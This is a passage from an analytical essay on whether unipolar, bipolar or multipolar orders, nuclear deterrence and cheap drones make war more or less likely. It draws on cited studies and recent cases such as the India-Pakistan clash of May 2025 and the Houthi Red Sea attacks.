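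Battle deaths exclude massacres of civilians, which UCDP records separately as one-sided violence. In 1994 the genocide in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, so a decade that looks fairly calm in the table contains the deadliest year since the Cold War. In 2025 one-sided violence killed about 76,500 people, many of them after a paramilitary force took the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Including these deaths and those from fighting between non-state groups, the total for 2025 was about 244,600, or 3 per 100,000 people.

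Most wars in the period were civil wars. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) cites 38 interstate wars since 1946, with an average of 93,334 battle deaths, and 191 civil wars, with an average of 20,858. These averages imply about 3.5 million battle deaths in interstate wars and 4 million in civil wars. Neither figure includes colonial wars such as France's war in Algeria.

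The superpowers never fought each other openly, which fits Waltz's argument for bipolarity, but they fought or armed others in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. The Afghan war killed around 30,000 people a year while Soviet troops and American weapons sustained it. The figure fell to about 5,000 after the Soviet withdrawal, a drop that Clauset and colleagues link to reduced foreign support for both sides. A bipolar order can therefore keep its two leaders from fighting each other while making other countries' wars deadlier.

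The lower death tolls of the 1990s did not last. According to Rustad, more people died in battle from 2021 to 2025 than in the previous twenty years. The US was the world's strongest military power throughout, so its lead alone cannot explain both the lower tolls and the return of heavy fighting.

### The case for one clear leader

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance would last and keep the peace. Earlier great powers had fought over which of them would lead, but after 1991 no other state could hope to win such a contest, so none had a reason to start one. Weaker states would do better to side with the US than to arm against it, and the US had both the means and the motive to calm disputes among them. Wohlforth thought the main danger was that the US would stop trying to do so.

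He also argued that states are less likely to misjudge relative strength when one has a large lead, because there is little doubt which side will win once the leader joins a dispute. In Fearon's model, this could make a settlement easier to reach. If each side's losses from fighting equal 0.1 of the prize, the two can still find a settlement as long as their estimates of the odds differ by no more than 0.2. Two states of similar strength might each put their own chance of victory at 0.7, in which case their estimates of either side's chance would differ by 0.4. If both can see that one side's chance is between 0.95 and 1, their estimates cannot differ by more than 0.05.

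A state's large lead in power does not remove doubt about whether it will fight. When Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990, he knew the US was stronger than Iraq, but he expected it to accept the conquest. American leaders were themselves unsure at first whether to fight. A US-led coalition drove his army out in early 1991.

### Why a sole great power still fights

Monteiro's reply, *Unrest Assured* (winter 2011–12), accepts that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but argues that other kinds of war become more likely, above all between that power and weak states outside its protection. In a bipolar order, such a state could look for a patron in the other camp. Iraq had relied on the Soviet Union, and after Iraq's defeat in 1991 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, lamented, "We don't have a patron anymore."

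A state in this position has no ally strong enough to help it and cannot be sure that the leader will remain restrained, so it has good reason to build up its own forces and preferably to acquire nuclear weapons. The leader has equally good reason to object, because a better-armed opponent would be harder to coerce and might prompt its neighbours to arm as well. The weak state would remain exposed permanently if it gave way, but resisting might provoke a preventive war. Both sides face a commitment problem because the leader cannot bind itself to leave a disarmed state alone and the weak state cannot bind itself to stay weak.

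Some weak states also test how much the leader will tolerate. In 1999 Serbia's government misjudged how NATO, the American-led alliance, would respond to its violence in Kosovo. It counted on Russia to get NATO's bombing stopped, but Russia eventually pressed it to accept NATO's terms. While the US was occupied there, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir and started the Kargil War. Monteiro takes this as a sign that a leader busy with one war has less attention for preventing others, though Pakistan had drawn up similar plans years earlier.

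Monteiro finds that the US was at war in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq for a total of 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. To compare this with earlier periods, he counts "great-power years", so two great powers observed for ten years count as twenty. The last row of the table uses his totals but divides the wars by calendar years.

| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–89 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
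|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Share of them at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Interstate wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Monteiro's figures are averages across the great powers. The multipolar period had about six great powers at a time, so a war that involved only one of them barely changes its average, while every war the US fought after 1990 counts in full because the US was the only great power. Per calendar year, great powers entered wars most often in the multipolar period and least often in the bipolar one. Monteiro's figures show that the unipolar leader fought unusually often, but they cannot show that the world was more violent.

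Wohlforth (2012) made a similar objection, calling the measure a convoluted way to say "Iraq and Afghanistan". He pointed out that the years after 1990 were the most peaceful since the seventeenth century, measured by the number of wars, the number of deaths or an individual's risk of dying in war. More than 90 per cent of the casualties and spending in America's wars since 1990 came from the long campaigns against insurgents in those two countries, which Monteiro's theory does not obviously explain because it is about relations between states. Wohlforth also questioned how much safety weak states had ever gained from alliances, since allies are often unreliable and can spread or prolong a war.

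He conceded that his earlier argument barely addressed wars involving minor powers, and that a large American lead could not by itself explain why major powers seldom fought. The US also had to choose to provide security in the regions that mattered. Monteiro notes that it largely disengaged from Africa after leaving Somalia in 1994, and the genocide in Rwanda began that April. The benefits of a dominant power depended on where it was willing to act, as they had under the tribute system, which protected Korea but did little for the peoples of the steppe.

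### Whether the long peace is a trend

No two great powers have fought each other since 1945, or since 1953 if China counted as one when its troops fought Americans in Korea. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that this "long peace" was part of a lasting decline in violence. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the peace could be due to chance.

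Clauset studied 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. About a quarter of them caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, and he classed these as large. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939, but every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003, when there were only five. He then simulated many histories in which the underlying risk never changed, keeping the real starting dates but drawing each war's size at random from the historical record. In 62 per cent of these histories, some stretch of at least 64 years had five or fewer large wars.

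Such lulls are common because war sizes are extremely uneven. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the probability of a war of size x is proportional to x^(−1.53). Wars at least ten times as deadly are therefore only about 3.4 times rarer, and one of them can cause more battle deaths than dozens of others combined. The median interstate war in the data caused 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused 16.6 million. Clauset estimates that, if the risk has stayed constant, the chance of another war that large is 43 per cent per century.

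The 62 per cent figure is weaker evidence of luck than it appears, because it counts a lull anywhere in a simulated history rather than in the post-war decades specifically. If each of the 38 interstate wars since 1946 had a one in four chance of being large, the chance of five or fewer large wars would be only about 6 per cent. That would make a real change more plausible, but 6 per cent is too low because scholars singled out these decades for being calm.

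Clauset also estimated that large wars would have to keep starting at the post-war rate for about 100 more years after 2003 before the calm counted as a trend by the usual statistical standard. In an interview with Nautilus he gave a range of 100 to 140 years, and added that fewer might be enough with a model that included who fought, where and why.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar answer by a simpler method. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, a summary of his research, reports an average of two systemic wars a century over the past five centuries, or a 2 per cent risk in any one year. If that risk had not changed, the chance of no systemic war between 1945 and 2026 would still be about 19 per cent. It would fall below 5 per cent only after about 150 years, in 2095.

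Other statisticians do find a change. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) found that the pattern of deaths shifted around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and also around the 1830s and 1994. Clauset allows that the risk may have changed after 1945, but thinks a dramatic change would already be visible in his data. He also suggests that peace among the European powers may have coincided with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the world total much the same.

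Both Clauset and Braumoeller object to measuring a decline in war by deaths per head. World population has grown so fast that the rate would fall even if wars stayed as frequent and as deadly. Dividing by world population also implies, in Clauset's example, that a doubling of Canada's population should make a war in Yemen deadlier. These are good reasons not to treat a falling rate as proof that governments have become less warlike, but an average person's risk of dying in battle was still far lower in 2025 than in the early 1950s.

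That risk could rise again quickly. In the records that Clauset and colleagues studied, a war's yearly deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold the next year as to fall tenfold. Very large civil wars tended to subside, but interstate wars remained at risk of escalating further. The eight interstate conflicts of 2025 are therefore more worrying than their small share of the total suggests.

### Other causes of peace

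Even a decline in war would not show that polarity had caused it. Trade gives countries more to lose from a war. Elected governments may find it easier to settle disputes with one another, or harder to persuade their voters to fight. Since 1945 most governments have refused to recognise territory taken by force, which makes conquest less worthwhile. Nuclear weapons also spread over the same decades.

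In *Only the dead* (2019), Braumoeller gives most weight to international orders, meaning shared expectations that let countries work together. His examples are the Concert of Europe, under which the great powers consulted each other after 1815, and the post-war West. He rejects Pinker's emphasis on humanitarian values.

Scholars can test some of these causes by comparing pairs of states, since some pairs trade heavily and others hardly at all, but the results depend on which conflicts they count. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeated an earlier analysis of trade and military disputes, using full-scale wars instead of disputes, and found no effect. Such wars are rare, so the analysis could easily have missed a small effect.

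Polarity is harder to test because it is the same for every pair of states in any given year. The thousands of pairs observed since 1945 therefore provide only two cases, one bipolar and one unipolar, and a single transition between them. Much else changed at the same time. The Soviet collapse left the US without an equal, but it also brought elections and open markets to much of eastern Europe and cut off arms to many of the governments and rebels that Moscow had supported.

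The causes of peace also affect one another. The coalition that freed Kuwait was able to enforce the norm against conquest because the US had the forces and no rival superpower stood in the way. Clauset warns that some of these causes may eventually undermine peace, as when closer economic ties provoke a nationalist reaction.

### How many powers there are now

Scholars disagree about which kind of order exists in 2026. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks argued in 2023 that it was still unipolar, because no other state came close to American power and few were balancing against it. Jennifer Lind argued in 2024 that it was bipolar, because China now meets the standard historians have used to identify past great powers. John Mearsheimer calls the order multipolar and counts Russia as the third power.

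Much of the dispute is about how strong a state must be to count as a pole. A critic of Brooks and Wohlforth argues in a Foreign Affairs exchange that great powers have never had to be equals. A pole needs enough strength to influence the leading state's calculations in peacetime and put up a good fight in war. By that standard Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union qualified, although each was weaker than the leading state. Counting warships, economic output or AI chips would also produce different rankings.

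The lack of balancing is also doubtful evidence. Brooks and Wohlforth treat it as a sign that no other pole exists, but the rivals of Qin and Napoleon often failed to balance against them while there were still several great powers.

If the order is still unipolar, the rise in deaths from the heavy fighting since 2021 is evidence against Wohlforth's claim that one clear leader keeps the peace. If the order became bipolar or multipolar some years ago, the same rise fits his view that the danger grows as the leader's advantage shrinks.

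## The spread of nuclear weapons

Pakistan, Israel and North Korea can each destroy an enemy's cities, though none is counted among the leading powers. The United States first tested a nuclear device in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel has probably had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, though it has never confirmed this. That makes nine nuclear-armed states in 2026. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

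### The case for slow spread

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argued that war would become less likely as more countries acquired nuclear weapons, provided that the weapons spread slowly. He reasoned that a government planning a conventional war can hope to win and expects to survive if it loses. Against a nuclear opponent it could lose whole cities, and the prospect of losing two would deter it almost as much as the prospect of losing ten. Waltz contrasted the Crimean War, which Britain and France entered carelessly, expecting an easy victory, with the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

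In Fearon's model, the more destructive a war would be, the wider the range of settlements both sides would prefer to fighting. Nuclear weapons also make private information about strength less dangerous, because a government can tell that war would ruin it without knowing which side would win. Waltz argued that a state able to punish any invader has less need to conquer territory as a buffer.

A nuclear state does not have to match the leader's arsenal to deter it. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, its guns made older battleships obsolete, but missiles do not have to fight other missiles. A crude missile still deters a much better-armed state as long as it can survive an attack and reach its target. Waltz thought only a breakthrough in missile defence would change that. He did not expect the spread of nuclear weapons to create a multipolar order, because a great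 power also needs a large economy and conventional forces. Small nuclear states could not become a great power by pooling their arsenals, since none would let an ally make a decision that might lead to its own destruction.

### Sagan's reply

Stable nuclear deterrence requires that nobody attacks while a rival is still building its arsenal, that each arsenal can survive a first strike, and that no weapon goes off by accident or without authority. Waltz expected governments to meet these requirements because they had every reason to. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book he and Waltz first published in 1995, the political scientist Scott Sagan objected that the weapons are handled by armed forces, which have routines and interests of their own. He searched the American record, where he expected civilian control to be strong, for signs that organisations fail to act in their country's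 interest.

Senior American officers urged preventive war against the Soviet Union well into the 1950s. In 1954 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the National Security Council that the Chiefs could guarantee success only if war came before the Soviets had plenty of atomic weapons. Truman and Eisenhower refused. Eisenhower asked officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and disaster from the Elbe to Vladivostok. Sagan fears that the officers' view would prevail in a state with weaker civilian control. But civilians in Washington also considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s and asked Moscow to cooperate, so the difference between soldiers and civilians is less sharp than his argument requires.

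His evidence on accidents is stronger. During the Cuban crisis, the US Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth on a scheduled test without considering how that might look to Soviet intelligence. On 28 October 1962, air defence controllers received a false report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had loaded a tape that simulated an attack. At a base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch them on their own, and somebody later altered the evidence to keep this from their superiors.

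### What each argument needs

Waltz's argument depends on some warheads surviving a surprise attack. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, independently of the others. It would destroy all of a ten-warhead force about 35 per cent of the time, and all of a fifty-warhead force about 0.5 per cent of the time. Few leaders would attack at either of those odds if each surviving warhead would destroy one of their cities.

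Sagan's cases show how the assumption that weapons survive or fail independently can be wrong. In June 1967 Egypt kept fighters in the air at dawn, when it expected an Israeli attack, and landed them all at 7:30. The Israelis struck at 7:45 and destroyed most of the force on the ground. In the 1970s the US Navy tapped an undersea cable that carried the patrol orders of Soviet missile submarines in the Pacific, then kept an attack submarine trailing each of them. If an enemy discovers a weakness that every weapon shares, a force of fifty is little safer than a force of ten. China tested its first bomb in 1964 but had no secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s, and it was not attacked in that period. Waltz can treat this as proof that a little uncertainty deters, while Sagan can attribute it to luck.

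Deterrence also requires the victim to know who attacked it. Waltz thought no state would dare to explode a bomb anonymously, because it could not be sure of staying hidden. He also suggested that a state such as Libya would have to behave cautiously, since others might blame it for an attack it had not made. That may restrain Libya, but retaliating against the wrong country would start a second war without deterring the real attacker. A missile is easier to trace to its source than a bomb in a ship's hold, because satellites and radar can track the launch.

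The number of holders matters more to Sagan than to Waltz. If each holder had a one in 1,000 chance every year of a nuclear accident or an unauthorised launch, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be 36 per cent with nine holders and 59 per cent with eighteen. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. Waltz answered that a small nuclear exchange would stay small. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes his belief that a "few judiciously delivered warheads" would probably bring rapid de-escalation. This is the least supported part of his case, because no such exchange has ever happened.

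Sagan and Waltz both need central control of nuclear weapons, but this conflicts with ensuring that the weapons survive an attack. Dispersing weapons makes them harder to destroy but gives more people the chance to misuse them. Sagan recommends very small arsenals, with civilians in charge of the warheads and weapon components stored apart from the missiles. This reduces the danger of accidents, but an enemy that finds the stores could disarm the state with a few strikes. Waltz thought that ten real weapons and ten dummies would be enough to keep an enemy uncertain without much dispersal.

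### Nuclear pairs in the statistics

The usual statistical test compares how often pairs of states fight, year by year, when both, one or neither has nuclear weapons. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) applied it to all pairs in the international system and found that the odds of war were much lower when both states had nuclear weapons, although these pairs took more risks in lesser disputes. When only one state had them, both disputes and war were more likely.

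The result for nuclear pairs fits the "stability-instability paradox", a Cold War idea that the safer two states feel from nuclear escalation, the more freely they can fight at lower levels. (Stability here means a low risk of nuclear war and has nothing to do with how long an international system lasts.)

Bell and Miller (2013) reran the analysis with the same data and code. They report that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Using a method they considered better, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than non-nuclear pairs. Most nuclear states do not share a border, and a conventional war between great powers would be terrible enough to discourage them even without nuclear weapons.

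The increase in smaller disputes also disappeared once Bell and Miller accounted for how often each pair of states had clashed before both had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, for example, had fought three wars by 1971. Nuclear states did have more low-level conflicts with non-nuclear ones. Bell and Miller's *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) attributes this to new nuclear states expanding their interests, which brings them into disputes with states they had not fought before.

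In *No paradox here*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) show why the comparison is so fragile. They scored each pair of states for military conflict in every year from 1954 to 2010, giving zero for no dispute and higher scores for more hostile or deadly disputes.

| Nuclear states in the pair | Number of pairs | Total years observed | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
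| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Two | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

At face value, the scores make nuclear pairs 25 times as conflict-prone as non-nuclear ones. But five of the 44 nuclear pairs account for more than four-fifths of their total score, and 25 had no conflict at all. The non-nuclear group also includes many pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, that had little to fight about.

Wars are so rare that one case can reverse the result. If an ordinary pair of states had a one in 10,000 chance of war each year, we would expect about 0.1 wars in 1,115 years of observing nuclear pairs, even if nuclear weapons made no difference. The Kargil War of 1999 between India and Pakistan killed more than 1,000 people and so meets the usual definition of a war. Including it gives nuclear pairs nine times the ordinary rate of war, while excluding it gives them a rate of zero, which looks like perfect deterrence.

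Bailo and Goldsmith therefore tried to estimate what would have happened to three rival pairs if the second country in each had not acquired nuclear weapons. For India and Pakistan, they combined other pairs with a similar history of conflict into an artificial pair, weighted so that it closely followed the real one up to 1990, the year they give for Pakistan's bomb. After that, the real pair fought more than the artificial one, as the paradox predicts. China and India did not fight more than their artificial counterpart after 1988, and neither did North Korea and the US after 2006.

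A game-theoretic model by the political scientist Robert Powell may explain the difference. In it, nuclear risk helps a challenger that is weaker but cares more about the dispute, because the stronger side does not dare to use its full conventional strength. The model fits Pakistan in Kashmir, but it should also fit North Korea, where the prediction failed. The data on China and India end ten years before a clash in the Himalayas killed at least 24 soldiers.

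*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) models the incentive to strike first and finds that a stronger incentive makes conventional war much less likely, because any fighting could set off a nuclear strike. By that logic, secure arsenals reduce the risk of nuclear war but increase the risk of conventional war. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examines all international crises from 1945 to 2000. It finds that opponents of nuclear states were slower to turn to violence, but that crises were about as common for nuclear states as for others.

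In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) think earlier results were mixed because earlier studies left out indirect conflicts. They find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. This fits the history of the superpowers, whose weapons and money prolonged wars in poorer countries. The evidence that nuclear weapons restrain direct fighting is reasonable, but a statistical study cannot estimate the chance of a nuclear war between such states, because none has ever happened.

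### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India tested five weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan claimed six tests by the end of the month, as Sagan recounts in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*. The Kargil War came a year later. India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Gerchicoff (2013) argues in *Restraining Kargil* that nuclear deterrence best explains why the fighting did not become a full-scale war. But India's army chief at the time said that political leaders wanted international support, and Bailo and Goldsmith see no way to settle which motive mattered more. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes that the tests encouraged Pakistan to start the war.

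On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India attacked nine sites that it described as terrorist camps. Some were in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, which India had not struck since the 1971 war. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. Over the next two days, both sides sent drones across the border and exchanged artillery fire.

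Early on 10 May, India hit Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan fired missiles at Indian bases. Its military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, and the defence minister then denied that any meeting had taken place. A ceasefire began that afternoon. Donald Trump announced it and took credit, while India insisted the two armies had arranged it directly.

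An optimist in Waltz's tradition would stress how quickly the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 stopped. Each state had between 170 and 180 warheads, neither sent its army across the border, and together they acknowledged fewer than 100 deaths on their own sides. Their 1971 war, before either had nuclear weapons, killed thousands of soldiers and split Pakistan in two.

Someone persuaded by Sagan would cite the attack on the air bases. India presumably aimed at aircraft and runways, but Pakistani officers could have mistaken an attack so near their nuclear headquarters for an attempt to disarm them. The confusion over the meeting suggests signals are unreliable under pressure. Three years earlier, India had accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. The same accident on 10 May 2025 would have been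 far more dangerous.

The 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan gives some support to both views. Nuclear weapons probably kept either army from invading, but they did not deter the Pahalgam attack or India's response to it. India's raids have also reached further in each crisis. In 2016 its soldiers crossed the Line of Control on foot, in 2019 its aircraft bombed a site in Pakistan proper, and in 2025 it struck targets across the country. Both governments may be learning how much they can do safely, but they cannot know where the limit is until they have exceeded it.

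### Nine holders instead of twenty-five

In 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear states. Waltz counted seven in 1981 and expected there would someday be "ten or twelve or eighteen". Forty-five years later there are only nine, although dozens of states have the industry to build a bomb.

Alliances account for much of the gap between the number of states that could build nuclear weapons and the number that have. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue that a state wants the bomb if it faces a serious threat that no ally reliably covers, but can finish one only if it is strong enough relative to its enemies, or well enough protected, to deter an attack in the meantime. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection instead of building their own weapons. Taiwan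 began secret work in the late 1960s and South Korea in the 1970s, and both stopped under American pressure. Britain and France, which built their own weapons, doubted that the United States would risk its cities for theirs. In 2025, similar doubts led politicians in Poland and Germany to discuss sharing the protection of French or British weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this restraint into a general rule. It recognises the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 as nuclear states, and all other members promise not to acquire the weapons. The non-nuclear members accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency and get access to civilian nuclear technology, while the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The five have not disarmed,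 and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026.

Access to civilian technology can help a weapons programme. *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of sensitive equipment.

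These controls work because every bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons designers want about 90 per cent. A state usually needs thousands of precisely made centrifuges to reach that concentration. Plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to separate it from radioactive fuel. Both routes take years, depend on specialised parts that exporters can refuse to sell, and require buildings that satellites can photograph. Inspectors can weigh the material and check whether any is missing. Each bomb needs its own supply of material, however good the design. Seismometers can detect a test from the other side of the world.

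The knowledge was much harder to contain. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan obtained centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya had designs and equipment but had not produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003.

### Attacks on nuclear facilities

Large fixed plants also give an enemy something to bomb. In Fearon's worked example, a declining state prefers peace only if its cost of war rises fortyfold. A nuclear arsenal can raise the cost that much, but only once it exists, so the danger of attack is greatest while a state is still building one. *Unfair fights* finds that preventive conflict over an emerging nuclear capability is more likely when one state is much more powerful than the other. The stronger state expects an easy war today and has a large advantage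 to lose.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Waltz predicted the attack would strengthen Arab governments' determination and make them more secretive. Iraq did turn to hidden enrichment plants, and inspectors learned their extent only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. The US considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate Seoul, and North Korea later tested a bomb. Strikes have thus worked best against states that could neither retaliate heavily nor start again. Proposals to restrain AI projects by threatening sabotage face the same limits.

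In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its leading scientists. The US then bombed a complex at Isfahan and the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, the latter deep inside a mountain. The attacks wrecked much of Iran's ability to enrich uranium. But Iran already had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Enriching uranium to that level takes more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The material would fit in a few vehicles, which made it easier to hide than a large enrichment plant, and inspectors could no longer verify where it was.

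## The spread of cheap drones

An armed group can assemble an attack drone from parts that anyone can buy, whereas a nuclear weapon requires a rare material and years of work. Large armed drones, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, can circle for a day, fire guided weapons and return to base. One-way drones carry an explosive charge and blow up on the target. The cheapest are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot steers using goggles linked to an onboard camera.

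*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) counted three countries with armed drones before 2011 (the US, Britain and Israel) and 18 more by 2019. Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022), which covers only large reusable drones, listed 26 owners, and the group's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) listed 48. The other figures in the table come from ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, as reported by Lawfare and the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026*.

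| What the count covers | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| States with armed drones | 3 before 2011 | 21 by 2019 |
| States with large reusable armed drones | 26 in May 2022 | 48 in March 2025 |
| States that used drones | 16 in 2018 | 40 in 2023 |
| Non-state groups that launched a drone attack | 6 in 2018 | 91 in 2023 |
| Recorded drone strikes | 364 in 2018 | Over 42,000 in 2025 |

Counts of armed groups that use drones depend heavily on which groups are included. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) reports that 469 non-state groups had attacked with drones at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. allAfrica's *Drones* cites a count of 57 groups. ACLED includes gangs and militias with a single drone attack, so the number of groups that can sustain a drone campaign is much smaller than its total.

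### Why drones spread so fast

Colombian armed groups buy motors, batteries, cameras and controllers on the legal market, according to Infobae's *Colombia registró 442 ataques con drones explosivos* (2026). Manufacturers design these parts for farming, mapping and filming. Drones are hard to control even though China has more than 90 per cent of the world consumer market, a concentration that would normally make control easier. The same motor can lift a camera or a grenade, and front buyers and smugglers can bring in whatever a government restricts.

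Large drones spread because new exporters entered the market. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier states, is strictest about systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and the US long treated sales of its Reaper as exceptional. China, which never joined, sold armed drones to 11 of the 18 countries that obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Turkey is a member, but its TB2 carries too little to fall under the strictest rules. Of the 48 states on the 2025 list, 23 got their first armed drones from Turkey. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* points out that no binding treaty deals specifically with armed drones.

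Fighters also teach one another. *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption* examined 998 armed groups between 1995 and 2019 and found that ties to other groups were the best predictor of a drone programme, ahead of sponsorship by Iran. According to Daily Sabah's *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics*, a spokesman for Tuareg separatists in Mali told Reuters that Ukrainians had trained the group's members in a 30-day course. Ukraine's government denies supporting armed groups there. Groups also learn from their enemies. An ACLED analyst quoted in Europa Press' *Cárteles, insurgentes y terroristas* (2025) notes that gangs in Haiti took up drones just after the state and its contractors had used them.

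### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Azerbaijan lost Nagorno-Karabakh and the districts around it to Armenian forces in the early 1990s. In September 2020 it attacked with Turkish and Israeli drones. After 44 days Armenia accepted a ceasefire that left Azerbaijan with most of the territory it had lost.

A TB2 sells for about $5 million, much more than a short-range air-defence missile, so price did not favour the attacker. But many of Armenia's launchers were old Soviet models that could not reach a TB2 at its usual height. Azerbaijan also flew old biplanes over the front as bait. Armenian crews gave away their positions when they switched on their radars to shoot at the biplanes. Drones then destroyed the launchers and went on to attack tanks, guns and supply trucks.

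Human operators controlled the TB2s and chose their targets. The Israeli Harop, a one-way drone, can home in on a radar's signal by itself, but this requires no AI, and missiles have done it since the 1960s. Azerbaijan had ordered its TB2s only in June, and Drone Wars UK suspects that Turkish contractors flew them. If so, Azerbaijan acquired the capability before it had the skill to use it.

Even with drones, Azerbaijan had to fight a ground war. Its infantry captured the hill town of Shusha in close fighting just before the ceasefire, and the country lost about 2,900 soldiers overall. Armenia adapted too late, though better camouflage and fog gave its forces some protection. It has since bought French radars and Indian air-defence missiles.

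### The Red Sea since 2023

In November 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships, saying they were responding to Israel's war in Gaza. Their one-way drones cost from a few thousand to tens of thousands of dollars each. American destroyers shot many of them down with missiles that cost about $2 million each. Each shot was still worthwhile because a tanker or a warship costs far more, but a destroyer carries fewer than 100 large missiles and has to return to port to reload. The US Navy and Air Force therefore began to use guided rockets that cost about $30,000 each, as well as guns and helicopters.

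Most of the Houthis' attacks on ships failed, but they still diverted trade. Shipping companies sent vessels around southern Africa, which adds ten days or more to a voyage from Asia to northern Europe. Egypt's revenue from the Suez Canal fell from about $10 billion in 2023 to $4 billion in 2024. The Houthis could do this without defeating a navy because shipowners and insurers only had to judge the route too risky. Drones were only partly responsible, because the Houthis also used explosive boats and anti-ship missiles, including the missile that crippled the first ship they sank.

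The US bombed the Houthis for seven weeks in 2025, then agreed a truce in May. During the campaign, Houthi missiles shot down at least seven Reaper drones, worth about $30 million each. A superpower's large drones were thus as vulnerable as anyone else's to an opponent with missiles that could reach them. The Houthis' own drones mostly followed a programmed route or an operator's commands, neither of which requires AI. The group also supplies weapons to others, and ADF Magazine (2026) reports that it shipped drones to al-Shabaab in Somalia early in 2026.

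### Ukraine

An FPV drone costs about $500, and Ukraine's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million of them in 2025. The worldwide total of 42,000 recorded strikes that year therefore reflects reported incidents and misses most individual attacks. Many FPVs fail, but even if it took twenty to destroy a tank, they would cost $10,000, while the tank costs several million.

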